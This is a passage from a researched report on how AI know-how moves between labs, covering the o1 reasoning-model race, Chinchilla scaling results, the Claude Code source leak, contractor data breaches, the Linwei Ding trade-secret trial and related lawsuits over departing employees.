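Outsiders tried to work out what Q* was from its name. *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, records the popular guess that it combined Q-learning, in which a program learns how good each action is, with A*, a method of finding the shortest route. The post notes that someone soon disputed this, and links the rumour to DeepMind's plans for tree search, a technique that explores many possible continuations and had helped DeepMind's program AlphaGo win at Go.

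That was at best a detour. *Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, Du et al., 2025) describes how Moonshot's researchers later matched o1 on several tests with a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning and no tree search. A lab that had trusted the guesses of November 2023 could easily have spent months on the wrong approach.

Better hints came in July 2024, when the press reported a new name for the project, Strawberry, and a source compared it to STaR, a published Stanford method in which a model trains on its own successful reasoning. In August, academic and Google DeepMind researchers published evidence that extra thinking time could make up for a model's much smaller size. By the end of the summer, anyone paying attention could have put together a rough description of what OpenAI was doing.

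Rivals evidently had not acted on it. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, the closest feature in Anthropic's products was a tag that made Claude write some hidden thoughts before answering. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* judged that o1 took the idea much further. Buck and Anders have heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed the other companies already knew about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason. That is hearsay, but it fits the dates when rivals released their own models.

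| Rival's reasoning model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 28 November 2024 | 77 |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

No one produced a comparable model during nearly ten months of rumours, but two Chinese companies had one within 11 weeks of the release. The release explains the timing much better than the leaks do.

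It is less obvious why o1's release helped so much, since OpenAI kept the method secret. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) confirmed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to think productively, which ruled out many of the wilder theories. It showed scores rising steadily with more training and more thinking time, included a few complete samples of the model's reasoning, and reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming problems. Reuters' source had described only a system that could do schoolchildren's arithmetic, and some optimism about it. A research director can't get thousands of chips moved to a new project on that evidence, but can after everyone in the company has tried the competitor's product.

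Other explanations are possible. Reasoning models need a good base model to start from, and DeepSeek finished the one it used for R1 only in December 2024. DeepSeek had also published its own reinforcement learning method for mathematics in February 2024, so it already had much of what it needed and might have produced a reasoning model around then anyway. A private leak in the weeks after the release can't be excluded either. The rumour that Anthropic rebuilt the method in about two weeks would fit a leak, but it would fit equally well with a few clever people reading the announcement. But if insiders had given a rival the working method in early 2024, that rival would have had good reason to use it before September, and no rival visibly did.

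OpenAI's secrecy also seems to have worked rather well in this case. Its staff talked to people at other labs, reporters knew the project's name, and some competitors employed former OpenAI employees, yet OpenAI kept its lead until it chose to sell the result.

### Who knew about Chinchilla

The scaling results of 2022 look like the opposite case, in which several labs knew something before anyone published it. They concern how to spend a fixed amount of compute. A developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Training compute *C* is roughly proportional to the number of parameters *N* times the number of training tokens *D*, so the best choice for each budget can be written as

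*N* ∝ *C*^*a* and *D* ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*).

OpenAI's scaling paper of 2020 estimated that the best model size grows as compute to the power *a*, with *a* about 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much text. In March 2022 DeepMind, after training more than 400 models, put *a* at about 0.5, which means increasing model size and text by 3.2 times each. It then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly everything.

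Buck and Anders report that people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew this. They do not say how or since when, but there are some public signs of it. In September 2021, Sam Altman took part in an online meetup of about 250 people, mostly from the forum LessWrong. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI*, which is based on an attendee's notes, he said that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would use far more compute. He added that many people would be surprised how much better models could become without growing. Altman had the notes taken down because he had wanted the talk to be off the record. A week after DeepMind's paper, the LessWrong post *Is the scaling race finally on* concluded that OpenAI had very likely noticed the flaw in its own scaling laws.

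OpenAI had the means to notice it. In June 2021 its researchers published *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers*, which described a trained program that adjusted settings such as the learning rate during a run. The program made language models train at least twice as fast, and the gain grew with model size. So OpenAI knew nine months before Chinchilla that its curves depended on how well it had tuned each run, although the paper did not include DeepMind's conclusion about model size.

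A competent team could also find the error by repeating the work. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reran the 2020 experiments and traced the difference to three causes. The 2020 paper left out the compute used by the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of small runs, and did not adjust the optimiser's settings to the size of the model. With these corrected, the old method gave DeepMind's answer. DeepMind had suspected a fourth cause, the way the learning rate falls towards the end of a run, but Porian and colleagues found that this was not essential.

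Independent discovery therefore seems more likely than leakage. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who had led the 2020 work, were at Anthropic by then and had strong reason to recheck it. They may already have had doubts when they left OpenAI, in which case Anthropic's knowledge came with its founders. Conversations between former colleagues could also have helped. No published evidence distinguishes between these possibilities.

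Whatever passed between OpenAI and Anthropic, the news did not reach everyone who could have used it. It would have been easy to pass on at a party, because it fits in one sentence ("use a smaller model and much more text"), and it could save millions of dollars. Yet Microsoft and Nvidia announced a model with 530 billion parameters in October 2021. Google, which had the same parent company as DeepMind, announced PaLM six days after DeepMind's paper. PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, about a fourteenth of the text that DeepMind's rule called for in a model that size. PaLM's developers may have had other reasons for wanting a very large model, but they seem to have found out too late. Most followers learned the rule from the paper.

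### Code published by mistake

Accidents can release far more detail than conversation. On 30 March 2026 Anthropic published an update to Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, and accidentally included a source map. Companies usually scramble the code of such programs before distributing it, and this file let anyone undo the scrambling. *Inside Claude Code* reports that Chaofan Shou, an intern at a blockchain start-up, found the file and posted the unscrambled code, which was more than 512,000 lines long. Anthropic removed the package promptly, but by then people had made over 40,000 copies.

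Anthropic said the leak of its AI coding tool's source code was caused by human error in packaging, not a security breach, and exposed no customer data. It had made much the same mistake with an early version of the tool in February 2025. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also left nearly 3,000 files open to the public only days before the leak. The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, which revealed to rivals that a larger and more expensive class of model was coming. Anthropic announced the model in April, so rivals gained a few weeks' notice at most.

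The Claude Code files contained the harness, the program around the model that tells it how to use tools, gives it instructions and limits what it may do. They did not contain Claude's weights or Anthropic's training methods. A rival could read how Anthropic keeps a model on course through a long task and try the same approach with its own model the same week. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) calls this "a free engineering education". The code also had switches for dozens of finished but unreleased features. One feature let Claude review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones, and another kept it working in the background while the user was away. The files also included some internal data on model performance.

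Most of this was probably worth less than it sounds. Outside developers had already reverse-engineered much of Claude Code, and OpenAI and Google publish the source code of their own command-line coding tools. The plans for new features had not been public, but they would lose their value as Anthropic released the features. A competitor that copied the code into its own product would risk a lawsuit. Nobody has shown that any rival's product improved because of the leak.

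### Contractors that serve several labs

Labs pay outside firms to find people who write example answers, invent practice problems and grade what models produce. The firms' files show what a lab is trying to teach its models and how it decides whether an answer is good. These files are easier to reuse than most other documents, because a follower could use a good set of grading rules in its own reinforcement learning without the leader's chips or software.

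In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, then one of the largest of these firms, had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with the link could open the documents and edit some of them. Business Insider's reporters looked through thousands of pages in 85 documents. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, these included training data and at least seven instruction manuals that Google regarded as confidential. A competitor with the links could have seen which weaknesses Google was paying people to correct, but it is unknown whether any competitor had them.

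The breach at Mercor was more serious because somebody certainly broke in. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In March 2026 attackers tampered with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to many different models, and got into Mercor through it. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) notes that the hacking group Lapsus$ claimed the attack, which affected thousands of firms.

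The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor while OpenAI and Anthropic investigated, and describes the labs' training methods as exposed. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Mercor confirmed only a breach that may have exposed sensitive company and user data. Meta's reaction suggests that it thought the risk to its methods was real, but no lab has said which of its documents the attackers took, and no follower is known to have obtained them.

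A contractor can also spread know-how without any breach. A firm that has spent a year writing programming problems for one lab learns which kinds the lab rejects and which it reorders, and will naturally offer the next customer the kinds that sold well. Contracts can forbid the firm from handing over the first lab's documents, but its project managers will still know what good training data looks like. A follower that hires the same firm gets some of the benefit of that experience for the price of an ordinary order, and may never know which lab it came from.

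## The Linwei Ding case and other prosecutions for theft

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, secretly copied more than 1,200 internal documents about the company's AI supercomputers and later pitched a similar system to investors in Beijing. This is the best-documented theft of AI know-how because the case went to a full trial in January 2026, where witnesses had to explain under oath how Google missed the copying. Ding was convicted of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret with the intent or knowledge that it will benefit a foreign government or its agent. In the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first such conviction over AI. The judge overturned that part of the verdict less than seven months later.

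### How Ding copied the files

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to California at 23, took a master's degree and worked for two American chip companies before joining Google in May 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he developed software that made GPUs run efficiently in Google's data centres. The job gave him legitimate access to documents on the chips, the machines and the programs that ran them. He had signed an agreement to keep such material secret, not to take copies when he left and not to do competing work while employed there.

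According to The Wire China, a news magazine that reported on the trial, Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he converted 129 notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google account, and he kept doing this until the spring of 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors claimed 105 of these documents, totaling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets, which is why some accounts mention two thousand pages and others fourteen thousand.

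Google had software to detect confidential files leaving its network. Matt Linton of its security team testified that copying through Notes removed the details this software relied on, such as a document's author and original folder. The system that tracked uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day, so nobody was likely to come across Ding's files by chance.

Security staff noticed Ding once, after he uploaded 66 more files while in China on 2 December 2023. Some of the files contained information about Google employees, and staff suspected that he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. When an investigator called him on 8 December, Ding said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material. The investigator closed the case. During the same week, an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the California office at his request. Google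 had an alert for when an employee's badge and network connection appeared in different places, but the company failed to flag the mismatch.

At the end of December 2023, someone outside Google told the company that Ding had presented a start-up on stage in Beijing the month before. Within a day or so, investigators searched his history and found the uploads from 2022. The FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

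### Two start-ups in China

Ding had been talking to a recruiter in China since 2020. The recruiter put him in touch with six companies, mostly without result. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. Another company's technical staff pointed out that Google builds most of its own systems, so its engineers may adapt badly elsewhere. Yi Tay had much the same difficulty adapting when he left Google for Reka.

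Ding first spoke to Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu, in May 2022, the month of his first upload. In June Rongshu offered to make him its chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800. In August Yuan asked him to tell the software team about Google's internal library. Ding replied that they should discuss it when he was back. He wrote that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not once a person had left the job. This is close to the rule that Shawn Wang described for people leaving Californian companies, except that Ding still worked for Google. He remained on its staff while he was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023.

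After ChatGPT appeared, Yuan and Ding planned a supercomputer for training language models. In April 2023 they pitched the idea to three large Chinese investment firms, all of which declined. Sinovation Ventures wanted more detail on implementation. By then Ding had copied nearly everything prosecutors later charged him with taking. If he used the files for his pitch, they did not help enough to convince a specialist investor.

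Ding then left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. He applied to MiraclePlus, a startup programme run by Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive. Prosecutors said he sent MiraclePlus a video of Google's technology as if it were his own product, and set up an email account in the name of a Google vice-president so that he could act as his own referee. MiraclePlus accepted him and took a 7% stake. At its investor day in November, he claimed on a slide that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of chips. Besides Ding, Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

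### From 14 convictions to seven

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets, which the US Department of Justice announced in March 2024 in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. A new indictment replaced the original in February 2025. It sorted the material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

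The two charges require different states of mind. To be guilty of trade secret theft, a person must intend to benefit someone other than the owner, and must know or intend that the theft will injure the owner. For economic espionage, the beneficiary can be a foreign government or an "instrumentality" of one, such as a company it controls. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

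Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard the case in San Francisco, had doubts about the espionage counts well before the trial. Law360's *USA v. Ding* reports that in April 2025 he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country. He still let the counts go to the jury. Courthouse News reported that he ruled the law does not require a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft.

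On 29 January 2026, the jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours. His lawyers asked Chhabria to overturn the verdict, but on 29 June the judge upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

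The main problem was that Ding uploaded the trade secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023. That autumn he discussed an investment of 10 million yuan with a state-owned company in Shanghai and listed other state bodies as likely customers. He also applied to a government talent programme, promising to help China reach an international level in computing power. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

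Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with state bodies as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was certainly courting such customers, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria said they had never told the jury that the December download was a theft. Ding's lawyer agreed, and said the government could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial. So the acquittal depended partly on how prosecutors had argued the case.

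But Chhabria also thought the evidence from the autumn was weak. In his order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he noted that none of Ding's Chinese colleagues appeared to have government ties, and that nothing indicated Ding meant to hand trade secrets to an official. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors could reasonably object that a state-owned company benefits from a supercomputer even when it pays for it. Chhabria called this a rare trial in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence for one element of the crime, according to *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026).

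Ding's incompetence seems to have helped him. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of his intent. That makes sense here, since the prosecution had to show that Ding had state customers in mind more than a year before he approached any, and he seems to have made up his plans as he went along.

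Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports a fine of $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives it as $25,000. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss. Prosecutors wanted the sentence to reflect the loss they said Ding had intended. The sentence was much closer to the defence's request than to the ten-year maximum for a single count.

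The case is not over. Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, as The Next Web explained in *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*, but they would have to show that a reasonable jury could have convicted him on the evidence presented at trial.

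### The sanctions of October 2026

On 19 October 2026 the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities over the theft. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two MiraclePlus investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds.

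The State Department relied on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2023, which covers foreign people and companies that take part in, or benefit from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. The law does not require a foreign government's involvement, so the sanctions do not contradict Chhabria's ruling. The department had first used the law in February against a Russian, Sergey Zelenyuk, and two of his companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

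Officials can impose sanctions without proving the accusation to a jury. That matters for MiraclePlus because prosecutors told the jury that Ding had tricked it with a false reference and a misleading video, which makes MiraclePlus look more like another of his victims than a partner in the theft. It did acquire 7% of Zhisuan, and the State Department may count that as a benefit. The sanctions are likely to hurt MiraclePlus much more than Zhisuan, since MiraclePlus has other companies to finance and Zhisuan never got going.

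### What the files could have given a follower

The stolen documents described the hardware and software used to train and run models. None of the seven categories covered training data, training recipes or the design of Google's Gemini models, so a competitor trying to catch up would not have learned the algorithmic secrets discussed earlier. It might have learned how to use its chips more efficiently.

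| What Ding copied | Who could have used it |
|---|---|
| Instruction sets and internal specifications for the main parts of the TPU | A company designing its own AI chips |
| Design and performance of TPU chips, machines and systems | Chip designers, and perhaps builders of other very large systems |
| Design documents for the software that runs TPUs | Mainly someone with TPUs, though some ideas about sharing out work apply to any chip |
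| Design and performance of Google's GPU machines and systems | Anyone who buys GPUs and builds machines around them |
| Design documents for the software that connects GPUs and assigns work to them | Anyone running thousands of GPUs |
| Specifications for part of the chip in Google's network card | A company that can design network chips and get them made |
| Design documents for the network card's software | Mainly someone with a similar card |

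The first column follows the indictment. The second is a judgement from the descriptions there, since the documents themselves remain secret.

Most followers train on GPUs, so the material on GPUs would have been the easiest to use. Google buys its GPUs from another company but designs the machines that hold them, along with the power supply, cooling and networks. During training the chips constantly exchange results, and one slow connection can hold up thousands of them. As a hypothetical example, if better software raised the share of time that a lab's 10,000 chips spend on useful work from 30% to 40%, the lab could do as much as it previously could have with about 13,300 chips. Such a gain would matter a lot to a Chinese lab that cannot freely buy more Nvidia chips.

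The network card, called a SmartNIC, takes over networking work from a server's main processor. To make Google's version, a follower would have needed not only the design documents but also its own chip designers, a factory willing to make the chip, and time to write and test the software. Making the TPU would have required even more of each. Companies that already designed AI chips could have gained the most from the documents, because they could compare Google's choices with their own. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips.

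Even with the GPU documents, a company trying to catch up would still have had a lot to do. Ding had taken notes and screenshots of design documents, and the indictment does not mention any working program among them. Steve Novak, an expert witness paid by the defence, found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. But replication is a rather demanding standard. A design document can spare a competent team some tests even if the team never copies the whole system.

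Ding's claim that almost nobody else could build such a system was sales talk. In February 2024, just before his arrest became public, researchers at ByteDance and Peking University published an account of training a language model on 12,288 GPUs. So at least one Chinese company could already do what Zhisuan was offering, and others could read how. Ding's documents would have been most useful to a company trying to catch up that had plenty of chips but little experience of running them together.

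No known product came out of the theft. Chhabria found that Ding never used the documents to build one and appeared incapable of getting his start-up going, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or that he opened the notes after uploading them. A little of Google's technology may still have got out. If prosecutors are right about the demonstration video, it showed that technology, and a MiraclePlus executive watched it.

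Ding's conversations are harder to trace. Rongshu's chairman wanted him to tell the staff about Google's internal library, and he spent the following winter in China, when he was due to work there. Nobody has shown that he gave the talk. If he did, his colleagues could have learned more by questioning him for an hour than by reading 14,000 pages of notes, and Google's logs would have no record of it.

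### Other prosecutions

In 2025, a judge sentenced another engineer, Chenguang Gong, to 46 months in prison, nearly four times as long as Ding's sentence, and fined him $100,000. Gong, who had managed chip design for a company in southern California, pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had transferred more than 3,600 files on technology for detecting missile launches and for helping fighter planes escape heat-seeking missiles. The files concerned military sensors, which may explain the longer sentence.

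Two older cases are closer to Ding's in subject. One is that of Peter Kisang Kim, who took trade secrets from the chip company Broadcom in his last days there and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Kim pleaded guilty in 2022. His eight-month sentence was shorter than Ding's, although Ding, who pleaded not guilty, apparently never used what he took.

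Google was also the victim in the case of Anthony Levandowski, who worked on its self-driving cars and later became an executive at Uber. Prosecutors charged him with 33 counts of stealing trade secrets, and he admitted one. He was sentenced to 18 months and ordered to pay Google about $756,000 in restitution, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail*. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of his sentence. No foreign country was involved, so a count limited to thefts linked to China would leave out one of the best-known thefts from an AI project.

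Espionage charges have also failed outside AI. In July 2026 prosecutors dropped their case against Pangang, a group of Chinese state-owned companies, one week into the trial. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* notes that they gave no explanation. The beneficiary in that case clearly belonged to the state. In February 2026 a jury acquitted John Rogers, a former adviser to the US Federal Reserve, of conspiring to steal confidential documents for Chinese intelligence agents but convicted him of making a false statement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026).

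Three failures in a year are not enough to establish a failure rate, since other cases may have ended differently. But a count of espionage convictions would clearly miss much of the theft that courts have confirmed. Kim, Gong and Levandowski all admitted to ordinary theft, and in Ding's case only the convictions for ordinary theft still stand.

### Why known cases do not measure theft

Courts can only try people who get caught. Four known thefts could mean about eight in all if half are discovered, or about 400 if only one in a hundred is. Nobody knows what fraction of thefts from AI labs are discovered, so the known cases show that thefts happen but put no upper limit on how many there are.

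Ding's case does suggest that *p* was low at Google in 2022 and 2023, at least for people who copied files the way he did. He went undetected for 19 months. When Google noticed some of his uploads, he explained them away. He was nine days from leaving the country when the tip arrived, and it came only because he had advertised himself on a public stage. An engineer who had uploaded the same files, resigned politely and joined an established Chinese company might never have attracted attention. Google has presumably improved its checks since then, but other labs may have been no better at the time.

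The people who get caught are also unlikely to be typical thieves. Ding used his work laptop for nearly everything, including downloading a voice changer the day before his supposed referee was due to take a call. A trained spy would be more careful. If a hacker steals the files from abroad, there may be no employee to arrest. A lab that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the person quietly or bring a civil suit, and prosecutors choose which of the remaining cases to pursue. If Chhabria's suspicion was right, they pursue Chinese cases more readily than others, so a count of prosecutions would exaggerate China's share of thefts.

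It is harder to tell whether the known cases understate the value of what thieves take. Careful thieves probably choose better files and know a buyer who can use them, so the most valuable thefts may be the least visible. But labs guard their most valuable files most closely, and a suspiciously similar product from a rival gives them good reason to investigate. Kim's case shows that stolen files can reach a working engineer at a competitor, and Ding's shows that they can sit unused in a personal account, but two cases are too few to establish what usually happens.

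The labs could produce better evidence of how often departing staff take confidential files. Google already had the records of Ding's uploads, and found them almost as soon as it knew whose history to search. A lab could take a random sample of the engineers who left in a given year, search their old records just as thoroughly, and count how many had copied confidential files. The count would miss people who photographed a screen with their own phone, but it could include thieves who were never caught.

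## How law, contracts and lab security restrict the flow

Prosecutors could charge Linwei Ding because he had copied files. But most know-how leaves a lab in people's heads, and criminal law is of little use against that. A lab can still sue a former employee or their new employer, put restrictions in its contracts and limit what each employee learns. Governments can also stop some people from travelling or taking certain jobs.

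### What a departing employee may keep

Model weights and the methods used to train them easily qualify as trade secrets under US law, according to *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. But workers own their general skill and experience, even if their employer paid for their training.

The same piece of work can produce both a trade secret and a skill that an engineer is free to use elsewhere. Suppose a lab had found the rounding fault described earlier and kept the fix to itself. The fix could have been a trade secret until MiniMax published it, and an engineer who left before then could not lawfully have passed it on. But the engineer would also have learned to suspect the arithmetic whenever a promising method gave poor results, and no employer can own that habit. At the next lab, it might well lead the engineer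 to the same fix within days.

In principle, an engineer can be liable for using a former employer's trade secrets even if they took no files. In 1999 the supreme court of Washington State held that an insurance salesman who used a client list from memory was as liable as one who had copied it. In practice, the use of remembered secrets is much harder to police, because a remark in a meeting doesn't leave the kind of server record that copying a file usually does. The law also lets a company use anything it works out independently, and different labs often find the same thing, as they probably did with the Chinchilla results. Even an honest researcher may not remember whether an idea came from their last job, a paper or a friend.

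Some American courts may block a person from taking a new job if they could not do it without using their old employer's secrets. Lawyers call this doctrine inevitable disclosure. In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a former PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker Oats for several months, because he knew PepsiCo's plans too well to ignore them. California, where most of the leading labs are, rejects the doctrine. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that courts there think it would turn any employment contract into a non-compete clause. A plaintiff in California must also prove that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used a secret, because merely possessing one is not misappropriation.

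Labs try to restrict more information by contract. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against a former engineer describes an agreement, which every employee must sign, covering "know-how" and any other non-public information that a competitor could use to xAI's disadvantage. Read literally, that would leave an engineer with very little to offer other employers, but a California court might not apply it literally. In 2020 an appeals court there refused to enforce a trading firm's confidentiality terms because they were so broad that they effectively barred a former employee from his profession.

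### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872, and since 2024 its law has expressly applied the same rule to clauses signed in other states. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days.

British courts are more willing to enforce non-compete clauses. They presume that a clause is void but uphold it if it protects a legitimate interest, such as trade secrets, and goes no further than necessary. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was holding some British staff to such clauses. Developers working on Gemini typically had to wait six months, and some senior researchers a year. DeepMind paid them while they waited. Google said that it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote on X that people at DeepMind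 contacted him every week in despair about how to get out, and advised others not to sign. He was recruiting for a competitor at the time.

A detailed training recipe stays current for about a year. If a British contract keeps a researcher from joining a rival lab for that year, and the rival then needs three months for a training run, the recipe will be at least 15 months old before it reaches a product. The same researcher moving between two Californian labs could have it in use within about three months. British contracts can therefore remove much of the value of what someone remembers about current methods, though they do little to reduce the value of general skill.

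But Google also develops Gemini in California. A rival that wants to know how Google trains its models can hire someone from Mountain View and avoid the wait, so the clauses mostly protect what only the London staff know. They may not last, because in November 2025 the British government began consulting on whether to limit or ban them. The next section covers economists' research on whether such clauses help or harm innovation.

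### xAI against Xuechen Li

Without non-compete clauses, Californian labs depend on trade-secret law, and xAI has tested the limits of that law in court. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, who had helped train its Grok models and had access to every part of the system.

According to xAI, Li copied confidential files from his work laptop on 25 July, the day he received the last of about $7 million from selling xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI that was due to start on 19 August. The complaint accuses him of renaming and compressing the files and deleting his browser history and system logs. It also says he later admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. This is only xAI's account, though a signed confession would be hard to dispute.

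Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe (1)* (2025) reported that at a hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order. The order barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information. OpenAI withdrew its job offer.

Li has also been under criminal investigation. FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, according to Beck Reed Riden. When xAI asked where the files were, he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. The judge, Rita Lin, ruled that he had to attend questioning but could refuse individual questions. A criminal investigation can thus make it harder for a company to trace its secrets, because the person who knows most about where they went has a strong reason not to answer.

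### xAI against OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that eight of its staff had left for OpenAI at around the same time, that several had dealt with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and that two of them, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken source code. It also accused a finance executive of taking xAI's plans for expanding data centres. OpenAI replied in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that xAI had not alleged that OpenAI itself acquired, used or knew about the secrets. OpenAI said Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded before he joined.

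Judge Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The complaint described what former xAI employees had done before they joined OpenAI, but almost nothing that OpenAI itself had done. heise online's *No plausible claim* quotes her as writing that xAI might have claims against "a couple of its former employees", who were not defendants. xAI then asked for six months to look for more evidence. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she refused because xAI should have investigated before suing.

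The second attempt relied on what happened while OpenAI was recruiting Li, including a presentation he gave. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), xAI had not shown that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation. It also had not shown that OpenAI had induced him to take any or, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have disclosed any. Lin considered questions about earlier projects a routine part of hiring. Otherwise, she wrote, employers might be liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

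xAI has appealed. Its opening brief, summarised in MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026), argues that Lin misapplied the law and discounted supporting evidence from former employees. The dismissal does not settle whether Li stole anything, since that belongs to the separate case against him.

If the ruling stands, job interviews will remain a fairly safe way to learn about a rival. An interviewer can ask what a candidate worked on and how it went, and the candidate has to decide what to leave out. A lab that interviews ten people from one competitor and hires two has heard ten accounts of the competitor's work. Nobody has shown that labs interview people for this purpose, but a lab could benefit without intending to.

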